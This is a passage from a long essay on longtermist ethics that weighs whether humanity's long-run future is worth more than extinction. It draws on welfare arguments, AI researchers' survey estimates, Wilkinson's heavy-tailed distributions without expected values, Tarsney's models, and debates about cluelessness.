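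Brauner and Grosse-Holz first try extrapolating from today's world, with little success. Most people seem to have lives worth living, but 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, probably in conditions that make their lives worse than nothing, and most wild animals are small creatures that die painful deaths soon after birth. In their rough model, spreading this mix of humans and animals through space is good if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. If an animal has a millionth as many neurons as a human, it gets a millionth of the weight under the first rule and a thousandth under the second. Nobody knows which rule is right, if either is, and they say that changing their other assumptions could also reverse the result.

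In their better argument, Brauner and Grosse-Holz start from the fact that future people will have very powerful technology, so what those people want will largely determine what happens. They then compare what future people will want for others with what we would want after ideal reflection. These preferences could be parallel, meaning future people value what we would value; orthogonal, meaning they care about things we would find neutral; or anti-parallel, meaning they value exactly what we would think bad.

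Future people who reflect carefully will have more time and knowledge than we do, so their preferences should at least partly match the ones we would reach. If their values drift at random instead, they will probably end up unrelated to ours, because there are vastly more ways for values to be unrelated than to be exactly opposed. The deliberate effects of their choices should therefore be good on average. A contributor to *Discussion Thread*, a forum debate about whether to prioritise survival or better futures, makes a similar point: "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading".

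People almost certainly want to help others, or at least themselves, more often than they want misery for its own sake, but they can also deliberately cause harm without valuing it. As in the threats between Alice and Bob, someone may torture beings her rival cares about only to get his resources. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) lists other possible motives, including revenge, war games, religion and scientific experiments.

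We also have reason to doubt future people's judgement that their civilisation is worthwhile. A species whose members thought that no amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering would be less likely to spread, whether or not they were right. Any civilisation that fills the galaxy will therefore probably approve of having done so. Its values might be an idealised version of ours and still tolerate a great deal of suffering that we would condemn if we were not biased in the same way.

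Preventing extinction gives future people the option of not settling space if they see that it would be a disaster. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth fairly little, because people wise and unselfish enough to call off the settlement of space would probably have settled it fairly well, while cruel or indifferent rulers would carry on. In one of their calculations, where the value of the future has a 90% chance of falling between −0.9 and 0.9, the option adds 0.07.

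### Suffering as a by-product

Factory farming arose because people wanted cheap meat and were mostly indifferent to how the animals felt, not because anyone wanted them to suffer. A future civilisation could treat digital minds the same way if it used them as workers, characters in games or subjects of experiments. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects like these could outweigh the good that people do on purpose.

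They have two reasons to hope otherwise. Beings designed to be as happy as possible should produce far more welfare per unit of resources than beings designed for some other task produce by accident. And even a little concern for the beings designed for other tasks could make a large difference to their welfare, since a designer who cared at all would probably prefer them to be happy.

Suppose a civilisation spends 4% of its resources on minds designed for happiness and 0.1% on minds designed to suffer, a ratio of 40 to 1. It spends the remaining 95.9% on ordinary projects that use sentient workers. Each unit of resources is worth 1 if spent on happiness, −1 if spent on suffering, and −m if spent on the workers. The total is 0.039 − 0.959m, which is negative if the workers suffer more than about a twenty-fifth as much, per unit of resources, as the happy minds enjoy themselves (m > 0.04).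 The ratio of 40 to 1 hardly helps, because most of the suffering isn't deliberate.

The result therefore depends on m, about which we have almost no evidence. Ordinary computing might involve no feeling, in which case m is close to zero. Anthis points out that if minds can do dangerous or tedious work without being able to suffer, their builders may choose to make minds that can't. They may not make that choice if the capacity to suffer turns out to be useful.

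It also matters whether the beings who can suffer have any power to protect themselves. Farmed animals have none, and their numbers increased enormously during a century of growing concern for other people. Someone in 1921 who extrapolated humanity's moral progress would not have predicted this. Factory farming may be a temporary exception that cheaper substitutes will end, but the most numerous minds of the future could easily be just as powerless.

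### Whether suffering is easier to produce than happiness

A civilisation that produces more happiness than suffering could still be bad overall if the suffering is more intense. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that evolutionary pressure may have made pain more intense than joy, but that this pressure wouldn't apply to minds that people design. Our own experience therefore tells us little about designed minds. The same pressure would make it bad to spread wild animals through space.

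Anthis observes that when people imagine how many days of the most intense pleasure they would trade for a day of the most intense pain, the pain tends to seem larger. But he doubts that happiness and suffering have natural units, so he sets a unit of one equal to a unit of the other. The remaining question, how many resources each unit takes to produce, is empirical. If people devote 40 times as many resources to creating happiness as to creating suffering, the deliberate effects are good overall unless a unit of happiness takes more than 40 times as many resources to produce as a unit of suffering. If they devote only ten times as many, that threshold falls to ten.

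Good futures may also be more complicated than bad ones. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure with one containing only intense physical pain. He thinks the first might be good, but surely not very good, while the second would be vastly worse than nothing. If he is right, pain alone is enough to make a future terrible, while a very good future needs knowledge, friendship, freedom and much else besides pleasure.

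This makes the narrow-target view much bleaker. Suffering is bad however the other factors turn out, so we can simply subtract it from the product of scores in that view's toy model. The more factors have to go right for a good future, the less suffering it then takes to make the average future worse than extinction. With five factors, suffering has to average more than 0.031, and with ten, only more than 0.001.

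People who think value is fragile can't rely heavily on the argument from good intentions. A civilisation that wants to create happiness can probably work out how, but one that wants to create something wonderful in five different ways may fail and still produce a lot of suffering. A hedonist who thinks happiness and suffering are equally simple doesn't have this problem.

### Adding up the arguments

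Anthis tries to weigh the many considerations on each side systematically. He lists six kinds of argument for a positive expected value, six for a negative one, and others that could go either way. For example, historical progress counts in favour and humanity's treatment of animals counts against. He scores each argument by how strongly it supports one side, then combines the scores in several ways, on linear and logarithmic scales. He does the same with other people's estimates.

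The total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% of the time, weakly positive 30% of the time, and almost never highly positive. These figures describe how often different ways of combining the scores give each result, not how likely each kind of future is. Anthis himself says people should take all such estimates with "golf balls of salt".

The arguments also overlap. Much historical progress was deliberate, so the same evidence could count twice, once as progress and again as good intentions. Anthis tries to avoid this by splitting each piece of evidence between the categories it fits. A forecaster could instead build a model from separate factors, such as how much power altruists will have and how much suffering other people's projects will cause, and multiply each factor's influence by the resources behind it. This would make double counting easier to spot but would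 require many more numbers.

One argument is that future people will discover objective moral truths and act on them. For this to make the future good, such truths must exist, and people must be able to recognise them, actually find them, accept them, and know how to put them into practice. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is only 17%. A single score for "moral truth" doesn't show these separate steps. Estimating each one is more informative, although the 70% figures would still be guesses.

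Scores also don't capture the size of gains and losses very well. In the example at the start of this section, 69% of the probability is on good futures and only 1% on a terrible one. Almost any list of arguments about what is likely to happen would favour the good futures, yet the average value is negative if the terrible one is bad enough.

Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, doubts that anyone can predict whether the far future will be good or bad on balance. He points out that well-known calculations of the value of preventing extinction assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years. In Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic forecasting, experts' accuracy fell towards chance within five years. Some demographers think nobody should forecast population more than about 30 years ahead. Kruus thinks that if we are completely ignorant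 about the far future's value, we should treat good and bad as balanced, which makes preventing extinction less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

This is a good reason not to extrapolate trends in human welfare for a billion years, but it is less clearly a reason to think good and bad futures are perfectly balanced. Suppose the future will be worth either 1 or −1. If the argument from good intentions raises the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 51%, the expected value is 0.02. That is tiny compared with the best feasible future but could be enormous compared with anything a global health charity can do. People who are nearly clueless could therefore still have strong reasons to prevent extinction, or to hasten it if they lean the other way. They would be completely clueless only if no argument changed their probabilities at all, and the arguments about intentions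 and side effects probably should change them a little.

### What extinction is compared with

Even if humanity's future would be bad on average, it might be better than what would happen without us. Aliens, or another species that evolves on Earth, might settle the same region of space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think our descendants' values would probably be closer to ours than those of aliens or another species, since what we would want on reflection depends partly on human culture and the human brain.

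Suppose our descendants would make the universe worse by 1 unit, and that if we went extinct, another civilisation k times as bad would arise with probability p. Our survival is then better than our extinction only if pk is more than 1. If p is 20%, the other civilisation would have to be more than five times as bad as ours. That seems unlikely, especially as it would start much later and could reach less of space. The possibility of another civilisation should make pessimists less pessimistic about our survival, but it probably doesn't show that they should want it.

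Most things that could kill everyone are much more likely to kill only some people. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues that catastrophes that leave survivors would tend to make the long-term future worse, so preventing them could be good even if the future as a whole is worse than extinction. If a pandemic or war left behind a more brutal society that later settled space, both optimists and pessimists about the future would have reason to prevent that catastrophe.

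*Which World Gets Saved* points out that the average value of the future also depends on which disaster people avert. An asteroid is equally likely to hit a peaceful species or a violent one, but a violent species is more likely to destroy itself in a war. Suppose humans are equally likely to be peaceful, with a future worth 1, or violent, with a future worth −0.5. The average is 0.25, so stopping an asteroid is good. But suppose the chance that war causes extinction is 1% if we are peaceful and 20% if we are violent. Preventing those wars adds 0.005 in expectation from the peaceful case and subtracts 0.05 from the violent one, a net loss of 0.045.

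Rozendal's point applies to this example. Most wars wouldn't kill everyone, and a violent species that survives a nuclear war could well have a worse future than if it had avoided the war. Preventing war might therefore be good even if humans are violent.

Some people would also give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* argues that longtermists should choose in this way, and that it would sometimes lead them to recommend hastening human extinction. One rule of this kind starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the *square* of the probability of doing at least that well. Applied to the distribution of 30%, 60%, 9% and 1%, it gives:

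−x + 0.99²x + 0.69² × 0.1 + 0.09² × 0.9 ≈ 0.055 − 0.02x

Extinction is now better if x is above about 2.8, rather than above 15. The rule violates the independence condition behind the gamble-based scale, so anyone who uses it has to measure each future's value another way, such as by adding up happiness and suffering.

Pessimists would still have strong reasons not to try to cause extinction. They could be wrong about ethics or about the future, and a failed attempt could leave a damaged and more violent world. Trying would also destroy any chance of cooperating with the many people who want humanity to survive, including on reducing suffering.

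### What AI researchers expect

Hardly anyone has asked a large group of people to spread their probability over good and bad futures. The closest thing is a question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers to assume that such machines will exist at some point and to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 2,704 responses to this question, give these results:

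| Overall effect on humanity | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 14% | 9% | 5% |

The means form a probability distribution, but the medians don't, because they add up to only 75%. The mean for an extremely good outcome is more than twice the median, so some researchers give it a much higher probability than most of their colleagues do. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those researchers still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

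The averages look fairly evenly spread, with slightly more weight on the good side. They are hard to convert to a scale where extinction is 0, because the worst category gives human extinction as its example and so combines futures worth about nothing with futures far worse. The midpoint of the survey's scale is not at 0 either, because a "more or less neutral" effect presumably leaves civilisation going about as well as it would have otherwise, which could be much better than extinction.

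Suppose we assign values of 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 to the four better categories in the 2023 survey, and treat the worst as extinction, with a value of 0. The expected value is about 0.27. If a tenth of the worst category instead consists of futures worth −30, the expected value falls to roughly zero. If half of the category consists of such negative futures, they only need to be worth −6 for the same result. The same survey answers are therefore compatible with a positive or a negative expected value. The question also asks only about the effect on humanity, so a researcher who expected happy humans and miserable digital minds could honestly call the outcome extremely good.

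The results also depend on the label and the respondents. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted in 2025, but based on a survey more than ten years older) used the same five options but called the worst "existential catastrophe". Respondents overall gave the other four options 82%, which leaves about 18% for the worst. The remainder was about 19% and 23% in two groups with a more theoretical background, but only 6% and 8% in two more technical groups.

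The latest survey listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ* collected answers in December 2024, and the group published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the researchers gave a mean probability of 18.3% and a median of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question combines outcomes of very different value, since disempowered humans could live comfortably or terribly.

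Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey responded, and Portfolio reports that those at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Even a perfect sample would only show what AI researchers believe, and people who know how to train a model aren't necessarily experts on how a civilisation will treat its least powerful members. A more useful survey would separate extinction from worse outcomes and ask how bad those outcomes would be.

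### What it costs to leave negative futures out

Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill didn't discuss negative futures more in the *Better Futures* essays because they wanted to keep the argument focused on making good futures even better. He adds that neither of them thinks negative futures are very unlikely in absolute terms or that people should ignore them.

Leaving out futures worse than extinction is a reasonable way to divide up a difficult subject, but it makes the resulting estimates easy to misread. Suppose MacAskill's guess of 5–10% for the expected value of a surviving future covers only futures no worse than extinction, and take 7% as a middle figure. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1, a 1% chance of a future worth −7 would cancel that value almost completely. If most surviving futures are worth little compared with the best, as he and Moorhouse argue,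 even a small chance of a terrible one can determine whether survival is good on average.

Leaving these futures out understates the case for improving good futures over preventing extinction. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and including terrible futures lowers the average value of surviving futures from 0.07 to 0.02. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth 0.0002 instead of 0.0007, while a reform that raises that average by 0.01 is worth 0.008 in both cases.

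Ignoring values below zero hides some of the effects of trying to reach the best futures. Someone who looks only at values between 0 (extinction) and 1 (a near-ideal future) might support giving one ruler enormous power, if that gave the best chance of a near-ideal future. Suppose this plan raised the chance of a future worth 1 by five percentage points and the chance of one worth −10 by one point, while lowering the chance of extinction by six points. The plan would add 0.05 to expected value if the terrible future were counted as zero, but would subtract 0.05 if it were counted as −10.

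## The view that the future may have no usable expected value

The disputes so far, about how large the expected value of the future is and whether it is positive, assume that the future has an expected value. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2026) argues that it may not, because extremely good and extremely bad futures may be likely enough to leave the average undefined.

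He directs the argument at people who hold three views together:

- Impartiality: the value of a life doesn't depend on when or where someone lives it.
- Additivity: one outcome is at least as good as another if and only if it contains at least as great a total of value across individual lives.
- Expected value theory: the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

Each is plausible, and together they are a common route to longtermism.

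### How an average can fail to exist

The simplest example is the Cauchy distribution, which Wilkinson calls the Agnesi game. It is a symmetric hump centred on 0, and the probability density at value v is:

1 / (π(1 + v²))

The standard Cauchy distribution looks rather like a bell curve on a graph, but its tails are much heavier. There is a 6% chance of a value more than 10 away from the centre, a 0.6% chance of one more than 100 away, and a 0.06% chance of one more than 1,000 away. The chance falls only tenfold each time the distance goes up tenfold.

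To find the average, we multiply each value by its density and add up the results. The values between 0 and L contribute:

ln(1 + L²) / 2π

This is 2.2 when L is a thousand, 4.4 when L is a million and 6.6 when L is a billion. Every further factor of a thousand adds another 2.2, so the positive half of the distribution contributes infinity. The negative half contributes minus infinity, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

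Because the curve is symmetric, the two halves cancel if we stop at the same distance on both sides, but other stopping points give other answers.

| Range of values included | Average as L grows |
|---|---|
| −L to L | 0 |
| −L to 2L | 0.22 |
| −L to 10L | 0.73 |
| −2L to L | −0.22 |
| −L to L² | Grows without limit |

Every one of these ranges eventually takes in every possible value, so the distribution itself gives us no reason to prefer one answer.

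Repeating the gamble doesn't help either. With most familiar distributions, the average of many independent draws settles near the mean. But the average of a million independent draws from a standard Cauchy distribution has the same distribution as a single draw, so it still has a 50% chance of being more than 1 away from the centre. This is because one enormous value can outweigh all the others, however many draws there are.

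The Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, creates the same problem with a coin. A player tosses it until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player gains 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if n is even. The chance of stopping on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the contributions to the expected value are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they come to about 0.69. Repeatedly adding one gain and then two losses gives about 0.35, and repeatedly adding two gains and then one loss gives about 1.04. We can get any total by choosing the right order, even though every payoff is finite.

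Giving the best feasible future a value of 1 doesn't solve the problem. The 99.99th percentile of the standard Cauchy distribution is about 3,183, which can serve as the unit, but the values above it still contribute infinity to the average.

### Why the future might be like this

Wilkinson's quicker argument is that someone might one day play a Pasadena game with lives at stake. Any chance of this, however small, would leave the whole future without an expected value, because a billionth of an undefined quantity is still undefined. He doesn't rely on this argument, because we may know that nobody will ever play such a game. And even if we should give every possible outcome some probability, it doesn't follow that we should do the same for every possible distribution over outcomes.

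His main argument uses a model of what happens after our specific predictions run out, perhaps in a thousand years or a billion. Life has spread into clusters, and the expansion of the universe has carried them so far apart that a disaster in one can't affect the others. In any period, each cluster has some chance of founding another and some chance of dying out. The size of the total value is proportional to the clusters' combined lifespan. For simplicity, he assumes the average year of a cluster's life is equally likely to be good or bad.

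Wilkinson calls a simplified version of the resulting distribution the Aquila game. For values far from zero, its density is roughly proportional to 1/|v|^(3/2), so its tails are even heavier than the Cauchy distribution's. The chance of exceeding a given size falls only tenfold when that size grows a hundredfold. Averaging over values between −L and 2L now gives a result that grows without limit as L increases. The average of 100 Aquila games is about 100 times as spread out as a single game, not equally spread out, as Wilkinson says.

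The argument doesn't depend on good and bad outcomes being equally likely. Wilkinson thinks future people are more likely to aim at happiness than misery, and he allows for this with a skewed version of the game, which also has no expected value. It also makes little difference if some disasters could strike every cluster at once, as long as there is some probability that no such disaster is physically possible.

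The model's tails are sensitive to how fast clusters reproduce and die. Each cluster founds others at a yearly rate b and dies at a yearly rate d. If d is greater than b, each starting cluster leads to a finite expected total of 1/(d − b) cluster-years. If b is greater, there is a chance of 1 − d/b that the clusters never die out. Their total value could then be infinite, a possibility Wilkinson deliberately sets aside. An earlier version, Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* (2022), obtains the Aquila density by setting the two rates exactly equal.

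That would be a strange coincidence, but the expected number of cluster-years can be infinite without it for someone who is unsure of the rates. Suppose she thinks d exceeds b and spreads her probability evenly over small gaps between them, down to zero. A gap of 0.01 gives 100 expected cluster-years, and a gap of 0.0001 gives 10,000. Gaps between 0.001 and 0.01 are a tenth as likely as gaps between 0.01 and 0.1, but they lead to ten times as many cluster-years, so both ranges add the same amount to her average. There are infinitely many such ranges, so her average is infinite. If the years might be good or bad, her distribution has tails like the Cauchy distribution's.

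### Why no option would be better than another

Expected value theory ranks options by their expected values, so it cannot rank two options if neither has one. Any nonzero probability that Wilkinson's model is correct leaves options without expected values, so this problem affects every choice anyone makes.

A person choosing between Sugar Puffs and Frosties for breakfast may have no reason to think the choice affects the distant future. The two options are equally good, but expected value theory doesn't rank them as equal. Saving a child's life without changing anything else would make every possible outcome better by the same amount, but the theory doesn't imply that anyone should prefer to do it. It also doesn't imply anything about whether to reduce the risk of extinction.

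Wilkinson finds this absurd. He concludes only that expected value theory can't be the whole truth about risky choices if the other two views are right, not that nothing is better than anything else.

### Finite resources

One reply is that people can reach only a finite part of the universe, because the accelerating expansion that isolates Wilkinson's clusters also puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. If a finite amount of matter and energy can hold only a limited amount of value, good or bad, then every distribution over the value of the future has a finite expected value.

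This reply requires certainty or something close to it. Wilkinson mentions the possibility that our descendants create and settle "baby universes", which some physicists have taken seriously. If someone gives this a one-in-a-billion chance and thinks the distribution of value would then have Cauchy tails, her overall expected value is undefined. She can avoid this only by giving the scenario a probability of exactly zero, or by setting it aside because she knows it is false, and it is hard to see how she could know that.

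However, unbounded physics alone doesn't bring back the problem. A bell curve has no upper limit either, yet its average is well defined. Whether the average exists depends on how quickly the probability of vast values falls. If the chance of exceeding x shrinks like 1/x, the average doesn't exist, but if it shrinks like 1/x², it does. Someone could therefore take baby universes seriously and deny that they make the tails heavy enough to leave the average undefined. But this would require confidence about the relative probabilities of futures far beyond anything we have evidence about.

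Even firm limits on how good or bad the future could be may not produce a very useful estimate. A Cauchy distribution that physics cut off at extremely distant points would have an average of 0 if the best possible future were as good as the worst was bad, and 0.73 if the best were ten times that good. The estimate would depend on two limits that nobody has measured.

### Bounded value and aversion to risk

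The limit could instead come from ethics. If an ethical view bounds both how good and how bad a future can be, the expected value exists whatever the physics. A theory that capped only how good a future can be would give the Cauchy distribution an expected value of minus infinity.

Wilkinson discusses a related option, to keep adding up value without limit but rank gambles by their expected *utility*, which rises more and more slowly as outcomes become extreme. In the Aquila game, taking the cube root of the size of each value is enough to produce an average, though taking the square root isn't quite enough. But the cube root would also fail for a distribution with heavy enough tails, and only a limit on utility works for every distribution.

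The gamble-based scale may already require such a limit. Petra Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the four conditions behind the scale imply that utility is bounded. Without a limit, one could construct a gamble so good that even the tiniest chance of it would be better than any ordinary outcome, which would violate Continuity. One can avoid this conclusion by applying the conditions only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but then the conditions don't cover the distributions that worry Wilkinson.

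Kosonen shows that combining bounded utility with additive value means favouring some options that are better for no one and worse for some people. Suppose a million people can each have one unit of wellbeing for certain, or let a single coin toss decide whether they all get three units or none. Each person's expected wellbeing is higher with the coin toss. But if one unit each already brings utility close to its upper bound, tripling everyone's wellbeing adds almost no utility, so the bounded rule favours the certain option.

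Wilkinson also worries that we would be adopting an attitude to risk because it gives a difficult sum an answer. We would normally decide how much risk to accept by thinking about simple cases where our judgements are clear.

### Wilkinson's own rule

Wilkinson prefers to keep expected value theory and extend it. Under his rule, Invariant Value Theory, we order the possible outcomes from worst to best and cut off the same small probability from each end. We then average what is left and take the limit of that average as the cuts shrink to zero. This gives the ordinary expected value whenever there is one, and 0 for both the Cauchy distribution and the Aquila game.

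To compare two options, he subtracts one from the other at each percentile (worst outcome from worst, median from median) and averages the differences in the same way. Saving a child's life raises every percentile by the same amount, so it ranks higher. An older proposal, Relative Expectation Theory, compares percentiles without cutting off the ends. It can handle the examples of the child and the breakfast cereals, but not a change in the probability of extinction.

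The choice of equal cuts could seem arbitrary. If we cut half as much probability from the top of the Cauchy distribution as from the bottom, we get 0.22 again. Wilkinson replies that equal cuts are the only ones that always value a symmetric gamble at its midpoint. That is a decent reason to use them for symmetric gambles, but he doesn't think the future is symmetric, and it is less clear that equal cuts are right for lopsided gambles.

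The rule also violates Independence, so it is incompatible with the gamble-based scale. Wilkinson points to other results showing that any theory that keeps Independence here must give up some other very plausible condition.

It also implies that if the Aquila game is even slightly skewed towards good futures, any increase in the chance of survival is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. A one-in-a-trillion reduction in extinction risk would be better than curing every disease. If the game is slightly skewed towards bad futures, the same reduction is worse than any finite harm. Someone who lowered their probability of a good long-run future from 50.1% to 49.9% would go from being willing to accept any finite harm to prevent extinction to being willing to accept any finite harm to avoid preventing it.

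Wilkinson accepts that this is counterintuitive and suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has similar implications. His rule lets us compare options again, but the comparisons can be extremely sensitive to a judgement about which we have very little evidence.

### When a finite average depends on tiny probabilities

Even when an expected value exists, it can also depend on possibilities that almost nobody expects. The philosopher Christian Tarsney investigates this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by asking whether the future's importance grows faster than our ability to influence it declines.

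He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is on public health in poor countries, which he expects to produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is on reducing existential risk, and its expected value is:

p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here, p is how much the money raises the chance that civilisation exists in 1,000 years, which is t = 0. V(t) is how much better a year at time t is if civilisation exists than if it doesn't. r is the rate of later events that would cancel this difference, either because a new catastrophe destroys the civilisation the money saved or because another civilisation would have taken our place anyway. The chance that no such event has happened by time t is e^(−rt).

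Tarsney's two models differ mainly in V(t). In the steady state model, people stay in the solar system and produce about as much wellbeing each year as they do now, for up to 500 million years. In the cubic growth model, they spread from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars they have reached grows roughly with the cube of time. Each star supports 300 million people.

He deliberately chooses a very low p. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour for the next 1,000 years to survival, it could raise the chance of surviving by at least one percentage point. On that assumption, $1 million could raise the chance by 2 × 10^−14.

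The most important parameter, r, is also the hardest to estimate. The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all time is 6/r⁴, so a tenfold fall in r can make reducing existential risk 10,000 times as valuable. Growth is slower once settlers have filled the Milky Way and have to cross emptier space. The table gives the value of spending the money on reducing existential risk as a multiple of the value of spending it on public health.

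| Cancelling events per year (r) | People stay in the solar system | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If people settle other stars, existential risk is the better cause as long as cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If people don't, cancelling events must happen less often than about once every 83 million years. But the second threshold depends heavily on the low value of p. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually held 100 times as much value as today, a cancelling event every 170 years would be rare enough.

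We don't know which row or column we are in, so Tarsney averages over them. He thinks it would be overconfident to give space settlement less than a one-in-a-thousand chance or, given settlement, to give less than a one-in-a-thousand chance to r being a millionth or lower. These minimum probabilities are enough to make reducing existential risk at least 47 times as good as public health. If he also includes a one-in-a-million chance that each star could power computers running the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives, and a 1% chance that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light, reducing existential risk is at least 160 billion times as good.

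The problem is that the 47 comes almost entirely from a one-in-a-million scenario, in which the money makes a difference with probability 2 × 10^−14. The chance of both is about 2 in 10^20. On more optimistic views, the case would rely on far less remote possibilities. If $1 million reduces existential risk by one in ten million, and the favourable assumptions about space are each more likely than not, Tarsney thinks the relevant probability might be one in 100 million or more. He concludes that the case for longtermism survives if we are willing to maximise expected value whatever the odds, but that on some reasonable empirical views it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous value.

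His averages are finite partly because his calculation ends after 10^14 years, when the last stars burn out. Without that limit, someone who spread their probability over values of r all the way down to zero would again get an infinite expected value.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Many people feel that something has gone wrong when a one in 10^20 chance decides what we should do. A well-known example is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises you a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension if you hand over a little money. Even if you think he is almost certainly lying, you should pay him if you maximise expected value and he promises enough. One response is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero.

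This would give every distribution in this dispute a finite average, but the size of that average would depend largely on the threshold. In a skewed Aquila game, cutting off a billionth of the probability at each end instead of a millionth makes the average about 1,000 times as large.

The rule also must not depend on how finely we describe outcomes. With a threshold of one in a million, a one-in-500,000 chance of a disaster next week counts, but if we divide it evenly over the seven days, each day's chance is one in 3.5 million and falls below the threshold. This particular problem doesn't arise if we cut off the ends of the whole distribution, as Tarsney does when he measures how far a choice depends on extreme outcomes.

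A more serious problem is that people who ignore small probabilities can be led into a sure loss. Suppose a woman with the same threshold prefers a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving a billion lives to saving ten lives for certain. She holds a ticket with a 1% chance of giving her that long shot and otherwise nothing. Her overall chance of saving the billion is one in ten million, which she ignores, so she pays a small fee to swap the ticket for one with a 1% chance of saving the ten. If the new ticket wins, she pays another fee to swap the ten lives for the long shot, which leaves her with what her original ticket would have given her, minus two fees. If it loses, she gets nothing and has still paid the first fee.

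She could avoid this by deciding in advance not to make the second swap, but then she would have to stick to that decision even when she thinks the swap would be an improvement. Kosonen regards this kind of exploitation as a difficult challenge for the proposal.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism. The chance of an existential catastrophe this century may be far above any sensible threshold, even if one donor's chance of preventing it is far below. On Tarsney's figures, 500 billion grants of $1 million would together raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, but every donor who looked only at her own grant would ignore its effect. Kosonen therefore considers whether people should look at the probability that they make a difference together. Donors would then count their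 grants' effects, but they would need some way to decide whose actions to group together.

### Whether any single distribution is justified

All these proposals start with a single distribution with precise probabilities. A more radical objection is that our evidence about the far future doesn't justify any particular distribution. Someone who says there is a 52% chance that a surviving civilisation will do more good than harm will struggle to explain why the chance isn't 47%.

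The philosopher Hilary Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have many reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them. This is different from choosing between breakfast cereals, where we have no reason to expect one to be better for the future than the other. Andreas Mogensen has argued that even the overall effects of giving to a malaria charity are too uncertain to summarise in one probability distribution. He and Greaves both explore using a set of distributions instead.

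Suppose the future will be worth either 1 or −1 if we survive, and the distributions in someone's set give the good outcome anywhere from a 45% to a 60% chance. The expected value of survival then ranges from −0.1 to 0.2, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point could be worth anything from −0.001 to 0.002. On one common rule, she should reject an option only if some alternative is better on every distribution in the set, so she may either raise the chance of survival or leave it alone.

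A recent forum essay, *Should you go with your best guess*, argues against the view that rationality requires people to have determinate beliefs, or to act as if they had them. If our estimates are indeterminate enough, we may have no reason to think that the expected effect of most projects on the far future is good, bad or exactly neutral. This differs from Kruus's suggestion that good and bad futures balance. If they balanced exactly, saving one extra life today would be enough to make a project good in expectation. But if the project's expected value is indeterminate over a range from −0.001 to 0.002, adding a ten-billionth for that life leaves zero well inside the range, so we still can't say whether the project is good in expectation.

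Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees that there is a deeper problem here but attributes it instead to fragile credences, which are single probabilities that could easily change with more evidence or thought. We might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a distant civilisation being kind, but hours of research would probably change only the second probability. On this account, someone can act on a fragile credence of 52% today and still think further investigation would be very valuable.

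This explains much of the discomfort with precise estimates of the far future, and it still lets people compare their options. It doesn't explain where the 52% comes from, but a set of distributions doesn't explain where its endpoints come from either. If the lowest probability in the example were 51% instead of 45%, survival would be good on every distribution and the cluelessness would disappear. So anyone who claims to be clueless has to defend the ends of her range with the same evidence she considers too weak to support a single number.

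## Which futures count as worth about nothing

A common way to summarise a single distribution is to multiply the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the expected value of the future without one. This counts every catastrophe as worth zero, so anyone using it needs a rule for which futures are worth so little that they can be left out.

### Extinction as literal zero

The simplest rule is to leave out only futures worth exactly 0. In practice that means extinction and hardly anything else, because a ruined civilisation would almost never be exactly as good as an empty future. One advantage is that people who disagree about ethics can usually agree on whether extinction has happened.

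They do need to agree on what has to go extinct. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts with the extinction of the human species and finds two problems. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only *premature* extinction can be a catastrophe. And if our descendants evolve into another species, or intelligent and sentient successors replace us, the world need not lose anything of value. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, wherever it now lives. Greaves thinks even this need not be a catastrophe if, for example, an AI with no feelings replaced humanity but went on to create vast numbers of beings with excellent lives.

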